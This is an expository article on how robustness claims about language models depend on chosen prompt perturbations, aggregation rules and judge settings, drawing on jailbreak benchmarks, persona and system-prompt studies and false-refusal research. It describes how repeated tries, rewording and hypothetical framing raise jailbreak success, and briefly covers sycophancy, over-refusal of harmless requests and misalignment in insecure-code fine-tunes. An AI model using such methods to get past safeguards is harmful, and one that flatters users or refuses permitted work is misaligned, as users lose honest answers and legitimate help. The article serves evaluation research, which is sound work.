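# Which Prompt Changes Count in Robustness Claims About Language Models, and Who Decides

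## What a robustness claim says, and where the choice of prompts enters

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. In most products the prompt includes at least a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the developer or the company that deploys the model, followed by the user's message. Either part can include a persona prompt, which assigns the model a character or describes who the user is. The reply depends on all of this text and also on chance, because most products pick each next word by a weighted random draw. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies.

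Researchers call a model robust when some behaviour stays the same while the prompt changes. The behaviour may be answering correctly or acting safely, such as refusing to help with a fraud. Researchers test robustness with prompt perturbations, which are changes made to a prompt to see whether the behaviour changes too. A perturbation family is a group of perturbations of one kind, such as paraphrases, typos or personas.

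A basic safety test sends the model a list of harmful requests and measures how often it complies. A person, a keyword rule or a second language model (a judge model) determines which replies count as compliance. Some users go beyond plain requests, so testers also use jailbreaks, prompts built to get past a model's refusals. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) lists several kinds of test from the preceding three years: hand-written jailbreaks, automated search for prompts that work, curated sets of harmful content, and platforms that mix fixed tests with adversarial ones.

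The results depend on the whole prompt, including any system prompt, and not only on the user's message. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on testing a model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model on its consumer site, claude.ai, with the same model accessed through a programming interface without a system prompt. The safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. In September, Anthropic reported a similar improvement for Mythos 5.1.

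Developers' public claims about robustness vary considerably in how specific they are. OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The narrower claim specifies a kind of request and a set of tests. To check the broader claim, someone would first have to decide which prompts it covers.

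### Target, modifier, domain, tolerance

A general account of what such claims contain comes from two philosophers of science, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*. They start from ordinary speech, in which robustness is a property of one thing: a coffee machine is robust if it generally works. That leaves the range of situations open, and so gives a tester nothing definite to test. They therefore define robustness as a relation with several places. The target is the thing that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that the claim covers, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no intervention within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

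for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance; d measures the distance between two states of the target. The expression do(M) = m comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets M to the value m rather than finding it there. This is a natural reading for prompts, since a tester holds the model fixed, rewrites the prompt, and attributes any difference beyond chance to the rewriting. On this account, a robustness claim does not require anyone to carry out all the interventions, only that the target would stay stable if someone did. The claim therefore normally extends beyond the tested prompts to others of the same kind.

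Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user of the concept. They think a universal domain makes little sense, because for any model there are some conditions under which its performance drops. The tolerance also depends on the use: it should be lower for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. (A high tolerance makes for a weak claim, which is easy to get the wrong way round.)

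The definition needs two adjustments before it fits tests of language models. The original sets a worst-case standard, in which all changes within the domain count equally and a single outlier can break robustness, however unlikely it is. Reports on language models often give an average or some other summary instead, so a claim must separately state its rule for combining results. The definition also measures change from a starting point, so a model that complies with every harmful request, in every wording, counts as robust. Freiesleben and Grote accept this and say that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful for a model that already performs well. In safety work, a ceiling on failures is often a more useful tolerance than a limit on change, but either will do as long as the claim specifies which.

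Another reason not to insist on every change comes from Hornischer (2026), who takes up this account in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* and suggests that for a language model the "relevantly similar" inputs could be synonymous prompts. If a behaviour that occurs on one prompt must also occur on all similar prompts, and a chain of small steps connects any two prompts, then the behaviour must occur on every prompt or on none. A model that refuses a request about poison would, after enough near-synonyms, have to refuse a request about soup. Hornischer concludes that an all-cases standard with one fixed radius of similarity is too strong, and finds it more promising to require that the behaviour hold with a probability above some threshold. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, had already proposed much the same standard for image classifiers, asking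 for robustness to most perturbations rather than all.

With these adjustments, a robustness claim about a language model has four parts: a behaviour, the prompt changes the claim covers (its *admissible changes*), a rule for aggregating the results, and a tolerance within which the aggregated result must stay. In OpenAI's narrower sentence, the behaviour is refusing disallowed cyber assistance, and the admissible changes are whatever the company's evaluation set contains. The 91.5% is a share of requests, and we can't tell from that alone how many times each request was tried. The sentence uses a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of a tolerance.

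### Four aggregation rules

Suppose a tester puts the same set of requests to a model in m different variants, for example m wordings. Let F₁ be the failure rate under the first variant, meaning the share of requests on which the model fails, and so on up to Fₘ. Three common rules are then:

- average = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₘ) / m
- worst case = max(F₁, …, Fₘ)
- spread = max(F₁, …, Fₘ) − min(F₁, …, Fₘ)

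The average as written gives every variant equal weight, but a tester could instead weight each variant by how often it occurs in real use. The worst case covers only the variants in the test. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the worst prompts are hard to predict, so a worse one may well exist outside the test. The spread is the usual measure of sensitivity itself. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) applies it to accuracy, as the gap between a model's best and worst scores across variants.

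The same results can look very different depending on whether one reports the best score or the average. *State of What Art?* (2024), which compares models across many paraphrases of the same instructions, includes a rhyming task on which two models each reached 0.74 with their best paraphrase but averaged 0.17 and 0.15. A developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product can reasonably care about the best score, but someone whose users write their own instructions should care about the average.

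Spread and worst case also depend on whether the tester takes the maximum before or after averaging over requests. If a model fails on one half of the requests under one wording and on the other half under a second, both wordings have a failure rate of 50% and the spread between them is zero, even though the outcome of every request changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a local span, which takes the gap between the best and worst wording for each example and then averages the gaps. Here it would be 1, the largest possible value.

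The fourth rule counts a request as failed if the model fails at least once in K tries. If each try fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in one try is 1 − p. When the tries are independent, the chance of no failure in K of them is that number multiplied by itself K times, which gives:

chance of at least one failure in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how fast this chance grows. With p at 1%, it is about 60% after 90 tries and about 98% after 400, although no single try has become more effective. The rule matters because an attack success rate, the standard figure in jailbreak research, is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester can raise this rate by allowing more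 attempts per goal.

The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, then with 50 replies per request it will record a success on about 39.5% of requests that had none. Nguyen and colleagues offer the 1% as an illustration, not a measured error rate, but this accumulation is a good reason to check a judge on the whole procedure as well as on single replies.

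### An invented example

In this invented example, a tester has a list of harmful requests and two perturbation families: a large pool of rewordings and a large pool of persona prompts placed in front of the request. Each request succeeds 1% of the time when sent once in its original form.

| Invented results | Rewordings | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 2% | 12% |
| Best single variant | 1% | 6% |
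| Worst single variant | 4% | 20% |
| Spread | 3 points | 14 points |
| At least one failure in 20 tries | about 33% | about 92% |

The bottom row follows from the top one. It is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33, for rewordings and 1 − 0.88^20, or about 0.92, for personas.

Four statements are now true of the same model. It refuses 98% of reworded harmful requests. No rewording in the pool pushes its failure rate above 4%. Someone who tries 20 rewordings of each request gets a harmful answer to about a third of the requests. The model fails six times as often under persona prompts as under rewordings. A press release could use the first statement and a critic the third, and a reader who saw both might well suspect that one side had its facts wrong.

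Even with a set tolerance, whether a model counts as robust depends on the scoring rule and the mix of prompts. If the failure rate must stay below 5%, the model is robust to rewording by the average and by the worst case, but not by the 20-try rule. Whether it is robust to "prompt changes" in general depends on how the tester mixes the families. In a test with equal numbers of rewordings and personas, the average failure rate is 7%, so the model fails. If only one prompt in a hundred in real use carries such a persona and the rest behave like the rewordings, the weighted average is 2.1%, and the model passes.

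The 33% also depends on every request having the same 2% chance on every try, which is rare in real data. Suppose a tenth of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the others never do. The average is still 2%, but after 20 tries just under 10% of requests have succeeded. If 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the figure stays at 2% no matter how many tries there are. The curve flattens as p rises, so equal chances give the highest result for a given average. With independent tries, 33% is therefore the maximum. This is why Nguyen and colleagues warn against putting an average over unequal requests into the formula.

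The same effect appears in real experiments. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies from Llama 2 chat models to each of 100 harmful prompts, under many sampling settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes sampling more random). But the share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature, as more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

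Only part of the 33% comes from rewording. Sending the original request 20 times, unchanged, would succeed at least once for 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of requests. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2-7B with 50 unchanged requests. Their judge model counted none as successful when each got one reply, and half when each got 100. They recommend giving the unmodified request as many tries as the modified ones. A claim about rewording does seem to need that comparison, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of repeated tries.

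Published figures can differ even more than the invented ones. For one attack on Mistral-7B, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports a mean success rate of 15.9% over 36 variants. The rate was 81% for the most successful variant and 100% when success with any one variant counted.

Careful reporting can make each of these numbers clear, but it cannot settle whether the persona prompts belonged in the test. Researchers answer that question in four ways. The first is that a change counts if the correct or appropriate response stays the same after it. The second is that each change counts in proportion to its frequency among the prompts the system will actually receive. The third is that a change counts if an attacker with stated aims, knowledge and resources could make it. The fourth is that whoever makes the claim must first define the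 quantity it is about, and the admissible changes follow from that definition.

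## How researchers choose the prompt changes they test

Many of the types of prompt change tested today come from earlier papers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* gives a short history of the most familiar ones. FormatSpread varies only separators, capital letters and spacing, and its tests found accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. PromptBench imitates users' mistakes by changing characters, words and sentences. *State of What Art?* compared paraphrases across 39 tasks and 20 models.

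All three projects measured how well models perform tasks, so their findings may not apply equally to safety results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes format sensitivity in safety tests as "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

Results from teams that test the same family of prompt changes can be hard to compare, because each team tends to write its own code and small differences in the code change the test. *perturber* (2026) offers a shared catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families to fix this. The paper also measures whether each perturbation preserves the meaning of the text, which other researchers often assume, and this check exposed two defects in perturber's own software.

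### Where the families come from

Some researchers systematically select families of prompt changes from earlier work. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, 2026) searched three bodies of research and kept the changes that met two stated criteria. Others use a single existing list. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025) based their 15 personas on an earlier paper about bias. Heverin (*Prompt Injection Evaluations*, 2026) tested two older models with five families common in jailbreak research, including hypothetical framing. The models refused more than 94% of the variants, but for roughly three in ten of the original requests, at least one of 25 variants got through.

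Researchers can also take a family of prompt changes from existing software. *Evaluating the Effects of Prompt Perturbation on Bias and Hallucination* (2026) uses variations from the fiddler-auditor package, so much of the choice lay with the package's developers.

Researchers often hand-pick prompt changes when they want to check one result. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Its main experiment presents the user as a casual friend, and a follow-up repeats the test with one neutral framing and one that asks for an expert's honest view. Two extra framings can reveal that a result is fragile but provide only weak evidence that it is general.

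Researchers can better justify a hand-picked list of prompt changes by basing it on theory. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) bases its list on sociological accounts of how people protect their self-image in conversation. It tests short cues in which the user sounds confident or hesitant, asks for reassurance, claims that others agree, expresses distress or invites disagreement, as well as an instruction telling the model to judge independently. Because the theory predicts what each cue should do, the results can support or contradict it. Requests for reassurance and emotional pressure often increased sycophancy, while invitations to disagree and the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it.

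Language models now write many of the variants, though a person usually chooses the kinds of change to test. For *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), Gemini rewrote each instruction using five strategies, one of which was to change the tone to legal, academic or casual. The stated reason is to simulate the variety of real users' input. That supports varying the style, but it doesn't show how often users write in any of these styles.

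van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, also had Gemini write their variants, in their case of personal dilemmas from Reddit. Two people then audited 100 of them. Both judged that every one kept the central conflict, and 94% passed all the checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording.

Automatic checks scale better than manual ones. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 paraphrases of harmless requests that look risky. They kept a paraphrase only if software scored it as close in meaning to the original, different enough in spelling, and within a set range of apparent risk. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used seven families of changes to school mathematics problems, each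 with its own test for which changes to include. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a judge model to check samples of each type of change.

Researchers less often draw on developers' own documents. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, derived eight families of system prompt from existing benchmarks, published model cards and earlier research, aiming to match each family to something a real system prompt might have to do. Two other sources are logs of real users' prompts and automated searches for prompts that cause failures. Each involves its own assumptions about which changes count.

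| Study | Families | Origin | Validity check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | 15 personas, 9 phrasings | Earlier papers | Fixed templates; comparison without personas | Model and task matter more than persona |
| Anonto and colleagues | Paraphrases of harmless requests | Own rewriting rules, requests from three benchmarks | Automatic thresholds | Overall refusal rates hide inconsistency |
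| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Surface edits, point of view, persuasion, way of asking | Own scheme, variants by Gemini | Two people audited 100 variants | Way of asking matters most |
| Kamal and colleagues | 7, from paraphrase to answer order | Literature search | Stated criteria, no separate check | Belief questions are less stable |
| Huang and colleagues | 7 social cues or instructions, plus a neutral version | Social theory | Same situation in every variant | Effects follow the type of cue |
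| Golsefid | 7, each at five levels | Earlier robustness research | Separate entry test for each family | Breaking point differs by family |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | 8 safety priorities in system prompts | Benchmarks, model cards, literature | Does not apply: the prompts ask for different behaviour | Prompts mainly shift overall caution |

### Do deeper changes have larger effects?

In a five-day project in mid-2026, a team at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested how meaning-preserving prompt changes affect alignment evaluations. They sorted the changes into tiers, from surface changes such as typos and formatting to deeper ones such as sentiment, and predicted, as seems natural, that deeper changes would have larger effects. They also predicted that more capable models would be less affected.

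GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each original prompt, some of which made the same change at different strengths. The original prompts came from three tests. MASK measures honesty, APE measures whether a model tries to persuade the user, and the third, which the team wrote, measures sycophancy. Judge models scored the replies of 14 models that varied widely in general capability.

The team used only two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy so they could afford to run each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. The final run cost about $80.

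Neither prediction held up. Higher tiers did not produce larger shifts, and capability had no clear relation to steadiness. The effects of a given change differed across tests and models. However, framing the prompt as a hypothetical did consistently increase sycophancy. Less capable models shifted more, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. The team admitted that they were picking out one combination of test and change from many, but they found the result credible because earlier research had reported that hypothetical framing can get past safeguards.

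Changing the prompt seemed to affect scores. On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score differed more between versions of the prompt than between repeats of the same prompt. Most models showed the same pattern on the other two tests, but less clearly.

The small number of prompts limits the conclusions a null result can support here. Two base prompts with four runs each give eight replies per model for each variation, so a yes-or-no score can move only in steps of 12.5 points. If the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 18 points, even if the replies are independent. Many models' scores also started close to 0 or 1, which left little room to move in one direction. Pooling all 14 models reduces the random error, but every model was still tested on the same two or three situations.

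The team picked the taxonomy's dimensions by hand and assigned them to tiers themselves. They concluded that their selection was too narrow and too arbitrary, and suggested starting instead from dimensions that appear in existing datasets.

Larger studies partly support the idea of depth, at least for the text of a dilemma. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made surface edits to 2,939 dilemmas, verdicts flipped in 7.5% of cases. This is hardly more than chance, since verdicts changed on 4–13% of dilemmas when models received the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts.

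But how the question was asked mattered more than either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied, for example, whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, and whether the instructions were in the system prompt. Across different structured ways of asking about the same text, only 67.6% of verdicts agreed. A ranking by depth of meaning would probably have put such changes near the bottom.

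Golsefid instead assigns each test to a strength level, where possible, based on how much of the text actually changed rather than the strength she requested from the generator. Within each family of changes, she then looks for the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's starting accuracy. That level differed between families, and two otherwise similar models broke down in different places. All four models broke down under conflicting instructions. The tests used mathematics problems, so the result doesn't carry over directly to honesty or refusals, but it is a reason to doubt that one scale of strength works for every family.

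### Personas compared with other causes of refusal

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues varied four things together when they measured false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request: three tasks, nine prompt templates, 16 open-weight models of small to medium size, and 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. They did so because varying only personas can show that personas matter, but not whether they matter more than the study's other design choices.

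The tasks were to judge how two sentences are logically related, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. The nine templates combined three phrasings with three answer formats: free, label only, and forced choice.

Fifteen personas and nine templates make 135 combinations for every text. The team drew ten combinations at random for each text (a Monte Carlo method) to avoid running them all. This gave between 30,000 and 50,000 prompts per task. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot".

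On average, models refused 1.37% of the logic prompts, 5.64% of the politeness prompts and 14.68% of the offensiveness prompts. Differences between models were much larger. Llama 2-13B refused 87.36% of the offensiveness prompts, while Qwen 2.5-32B refused none. Across tasks and models, the average refusal rate was 14.67% for the Black persona, 12.34% for the White persona and 4.24% for the able-bodied persona. A statistical ranking of the four factors put the model first, followed by the task, the persona and the template. The team concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of personas.

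That conclusion fits some of the models better than others. On offensiveness prompts, adding a persona raised Llama 2-13B's refusal rate by 12.38 points from about 75%. It raised Gemma 2-9B's rate by 13.15 points to 13.18%, so almost all of that model's refusals depended on the persona.

The template's low rank also obscures its large effect on some models. With the free answer format, Gemma 2-9B refused 39.65% of the offensiveness prompts, about three times its average over the three formats. If the formats were equally common, as the sampling was meant to ensure, nearly all of this model's refusals came under the free format. The same holds for Qwen 1.5-32B. A persona study that used only forced-choice answers would have found almost no refusals from these two models.

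The ranking also depends on which options the researchers included for each factor. Llama 2's very high refusal rates add to the importance of "model", and a sample of only recent models might produce a different ranking. The persona templates for the logic task ask how a person from the named group would classify the sentences, rather than assigning the model a character, and a model might decline that request because it invites a stereotype.

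### Caution and the ability to tell requests apart

A system prompt that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may have made it better at recognising them, or merely quicker to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate these two effects with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and FA (for "false alarms") the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The two measures are:

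- discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests more cleanly, and a lower c means that it refuses both kinds of request more readily. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and under a new system prompt it refuses 90% and 20%. d′ is about 2.12 under both prompts, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.22. The model therefore refuses more harmful requests because it is readier to refuse in general, not because it distinguishes them better from harmless ones.

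Gupta and Tanwisuth ran 72 system prompts on 13 models, with the test requests held fixed. The prompts fall into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification, or offering safe partial help. Each family has prompts at three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level.

The choice of family had a small effect on d′ and a much larger one on c, accounting for about 8% and 29%, respectively, of the variation that the other factors in the statistical model left unexplained. Every model refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts, where c averaged 0.302, than under the "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.553. For a model with a d′ of 2.36, switching from "answer" to "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73% to 81%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions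 also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit prompts with a fallback rule, but had no reliable effect on d′.

The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, which answered 850 requests under each prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each because of the cost. Only eight of the requests shared by all 13 models were harmful, too few to say much about any one frontier model. The main result holds for the ten open-weight models alone.

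The measure also counts only outright refusals. If a system prompt leads a model to offer a safe alternative instead of refusing, H falls even though the model has not become less safe. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore also sorted replies into six types, using a judge model that matched a human rater on 68.6% of a small sample.

Unlike paraphrases, these system prompts are meant to change what the model does. If c shifts under an instruction to refuse more, the model is following that instruction. Whether the shift also counts against the model's robustness depends on the claim being made.

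### Factual questions and questions of belief

Researchers often give language models political or social surveys and read the answers as the models' values. Kamal and colleagues asked whether such answers are less stable than answers to factual questions. They required each family of prompt changes to preserve the intended task for both types of question and to test a known source of instability. Seven families met both criteria: paraphrases, spelling mistakes, near-synonyms, logically equivalent instructions, new answer labels, new formatting and a new order of answer options.

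The second criterion makes sense for a test meant to find problems. But because the averages describe changes already suspected of causing them, researchers can't use those averages to estimate how often an arbitrary harmless change would matter.

The team ran four model families on three factual tests and three sets of belief questions, with random sampling switched off. For each question, they found the most common answer across the variants and measured consistency as the share of variants that produced it. A consistency of 1 means the answer never changed.

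| Family | Factual questions | Belief questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Formatting | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Answer labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logical equivalence | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Across all seven families of prompt changes, consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief questions. The size of this gap depends largely on which families are included. With only the four that change wording or spelling, the averages would be 0.94 and 0.92, and a reader could fairly conclude that the type of question hardly matters. Most of the gap comes from changes to formatting and to how the answers are presented.

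The figures for answer order need some caution. Kamal and colleagues write that they tracked the correct answer through the reordering where one existed, but it is less clear how they matched answers to belief questions. If they compared letters, a model that kept choosing the same option would look inconsistent whenever that option's letter changed. The lowest possible consistency also depends on the number of answer options, so different answer scales could explain part of the gap. The gap also appeared for formatting and paraphrases, where neither problem has an obvious effect.

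### Which changes get tested, and which rarely do

Researchers often test paraphrases, typos, synonyms and formatting changes, mostly in the user's message. These changes are easy to make, and their effects are easy to score on factual tasks. Tests of refusals and sycophancy now also use personas and social cues fairly often.

Researchers pay less attention to changes in the system prompt, and even less to combinations of changes. The ARENA team varied only the user's message, one dimension at a time, and left system prompts, longer conversations and combinations for later work. Gupta and Tanwisuth do test system prompts, but each one isolates a single priority, while a deployed system prompt combines several priorities with conversation history and documents. We therefore know little about whether two changes that are harmless separately are also harmless together.

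The gaps are wider for agents, which use tools and act over many steps. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compares what earlier robustness tests cover and proposes 12 families of its own. In one of its examples, a coding agent's instructions contain an obsolete review procedure beside the current policy. This situation is common in workplaces, but a pool of paraphrases would not include it.

Some prompt changes matter only for models with a particular training history. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. These models gave more misaligned answers when the test prompt resembled their training data, whereas models trained on secure code gave almost none. A tester who doesn't know what a model was trained on has little reason to try such prompts, and standard questions can miss the problem.

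Researchers also seldom vary the prompt that tells a judge model how to score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of that prompt. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their structure or framing could move the rate by 20.1 percentage points. A study that varies the test prompts but uses only one judge prompt can't detect this source of error, and its estimate of the model's failure rate may be off by more than the effect it was designed to measure.

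## The view that a change is fair if the right answer stays the same

The simplest argument for judging prompt changes by whether the right answer stays the same is that a competent system should treat two prompts alike when they call for the same answer. For example, a person who can solve a problem about "$5" can also solve it when the amount is written as "5 dollars". If a language model solves only the first version, nothing about the problem explains the difference.

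Models do fail in this way. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed the names or the number formats in 677 school mathematics problems and gave both versions to three small open-weight models, with random sampling switched off. Depending on the model, 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems went from a right answer to a wrong one. Changing number formats caused this more often than changing names, at 63.1% against 27.3% for Mistral-7B. These figures leave out problems that went from wrong to right, so the net loss of accuracy may be smaller.

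A tester can apply this view without data about real users or a theory of what attackers can do. If a question has only one right answer, the tester doesn't even need to know it, because two different replies to equivalent prompts can't both be correct. The view also avoids Hornischer's difficulty with chains of near-synonyms. If each step in the chain leaves the right response unchanged, the right response to the last prompt is the same as to the first, however long the chain is.

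An identical answer isn't enough to make a change fair. "What is two plus two?" and "How many legs does a dog have?" have the same answer, but a model that can answer only one of them fails on the other because it lacks a piece of knowledge, not because of the wording. Researchers therefore start with one question, edit it, and use the right answer to check the edit.

### Formats, then paraphrases

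In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) designed FormatSpread to exclude doubtful cases. Its grammar, a set of rules for generating prompt formats, never changes the words and produces only formats that a non-adversarial user might plausibly choose. With only ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points.

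The format also affected which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. Both results were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals.

*State of What Art?* extended the idea to reworded instructions, where no grammar can guarantee that the meaning stays the same. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and a member of the team checked them by hand. About 90% were correct for one benchmark and 84% for another. After the team removed the incorrect ones, models still ranked differently from one paraphrase to the next, and the rankings agreed strongly on only two of 25 tasks.

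### How Brittlebench works

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta revised in October 2026, applies the same criterion to a wider range of changes. It takes eight existing benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice tests, and edits the questions in four ways:

- word-level changes: typos, missing function words, words split or run together, and extra spaces
- prompt padding: quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text
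- prompt augmentation: an added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase
- paraphrasing: new words, new sentence structure or a free rewrite, all by GPT-4o

Under the paper's definition, an edit preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. This definition concerns the task rather than the text, so a question full of typos can pass. The team had GPT-5 judge the four word-level changes most likely to fail: typos, missing function words, splits and merges. GPT-5 passed all but five of 2,400 cases (99.8%). In one kind of failure, splitting a phrase such as "greater than" changed the logic of the question. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

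The 99.8% figure doesn't cover padding, personas or paraphrases. The experts rated the paraphrases for quality on a separate five-point scale. They also compared each edited question with its original, and a garbled question is easier to understand right after reading the clean one. This could matter because the default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo.

The next step separates hard questions from sensitive ones. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. D stands for the question and P for the version of the prompt. Then:

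Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) is item difficulty. It measures how much the model's average score across all versions of a question differs between questions. E_D[Var_P(Y | D)] is prompt sensitivity. It measures how much the score on one question varies between versions, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by the total variance.

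An invented matrix with four questions and two versions shows the arithmetic:

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four averages have a variance of 0.125, and the variances within questions also average 0.125. The total is 0.25, so the brittleness score is 50%. Accuracy is 50% under both versions, so the spread is zero.

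The score depends on which versions the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds two more, and the model's results on both match its results on version 1. Prompt sensitivity then falls to about 0.094 and the brittleness score to 37.5%, although the model hasn't changed. *Brittlebench* lists among its limitations that the scores aren't fixed properties of a model, though they allow comparisons between models on the same set of changes.

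The score doesn't show how often a model fails, either. A model that answers two versions of each of 100 questions and gets only one of the 200 answers wrong also scores about 50%.

In the real data, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper bounds, because the team ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of a new prompt from chance. Chance can have a large effect, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found substantial variance between repeated runs on reasoning tasks. To separate the two, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) tests whether answers to the changed prompt differ from answers to the original by more than repeated answers to the original differ from each other. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar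 approach for jailbreaks.

### The family decides the verdict

The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the eight models lost under the most damaging change in each family, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
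| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

If the right answer is the only test, all of these changes are admissible, yet they support opposite conclusions. Llama 3.1 8B loses 21.6 points under padding and none under paraphrase. Claude Opus 4.5 loses 6.5 points under word-level noise and 0.4 under paraphrase. A tester who used only padding would find GPT-5 steadier than Claude Opus 4.5, and one who used only paraphrases would find the reverse. (Both companies have since released newer models, and the team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.)

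Some of these figures come from a single change. Llama 3.1 8B's 21.6-point drop comes from quotation marks, while spaces and line breaks each lower its accuracy by less than four points. Its accuracy with quotation marks is 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so part of the drop may come from replies that the scoring program couldn't read.

Someone who holds the view strictly can reply that every admissible change counts, so a model should be judged by its worst result. The verdict then no longer depends on the family of changes, but it is the same for every model, since all eight lose at least 6.5 points under some word-level change. That may be a fair judgment, though it doesn't help anyone choose between them. An average would be more useful for choosing, but it needs a weight for each family, and requiring the right answer to stay the same doesn't determine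 those weights.

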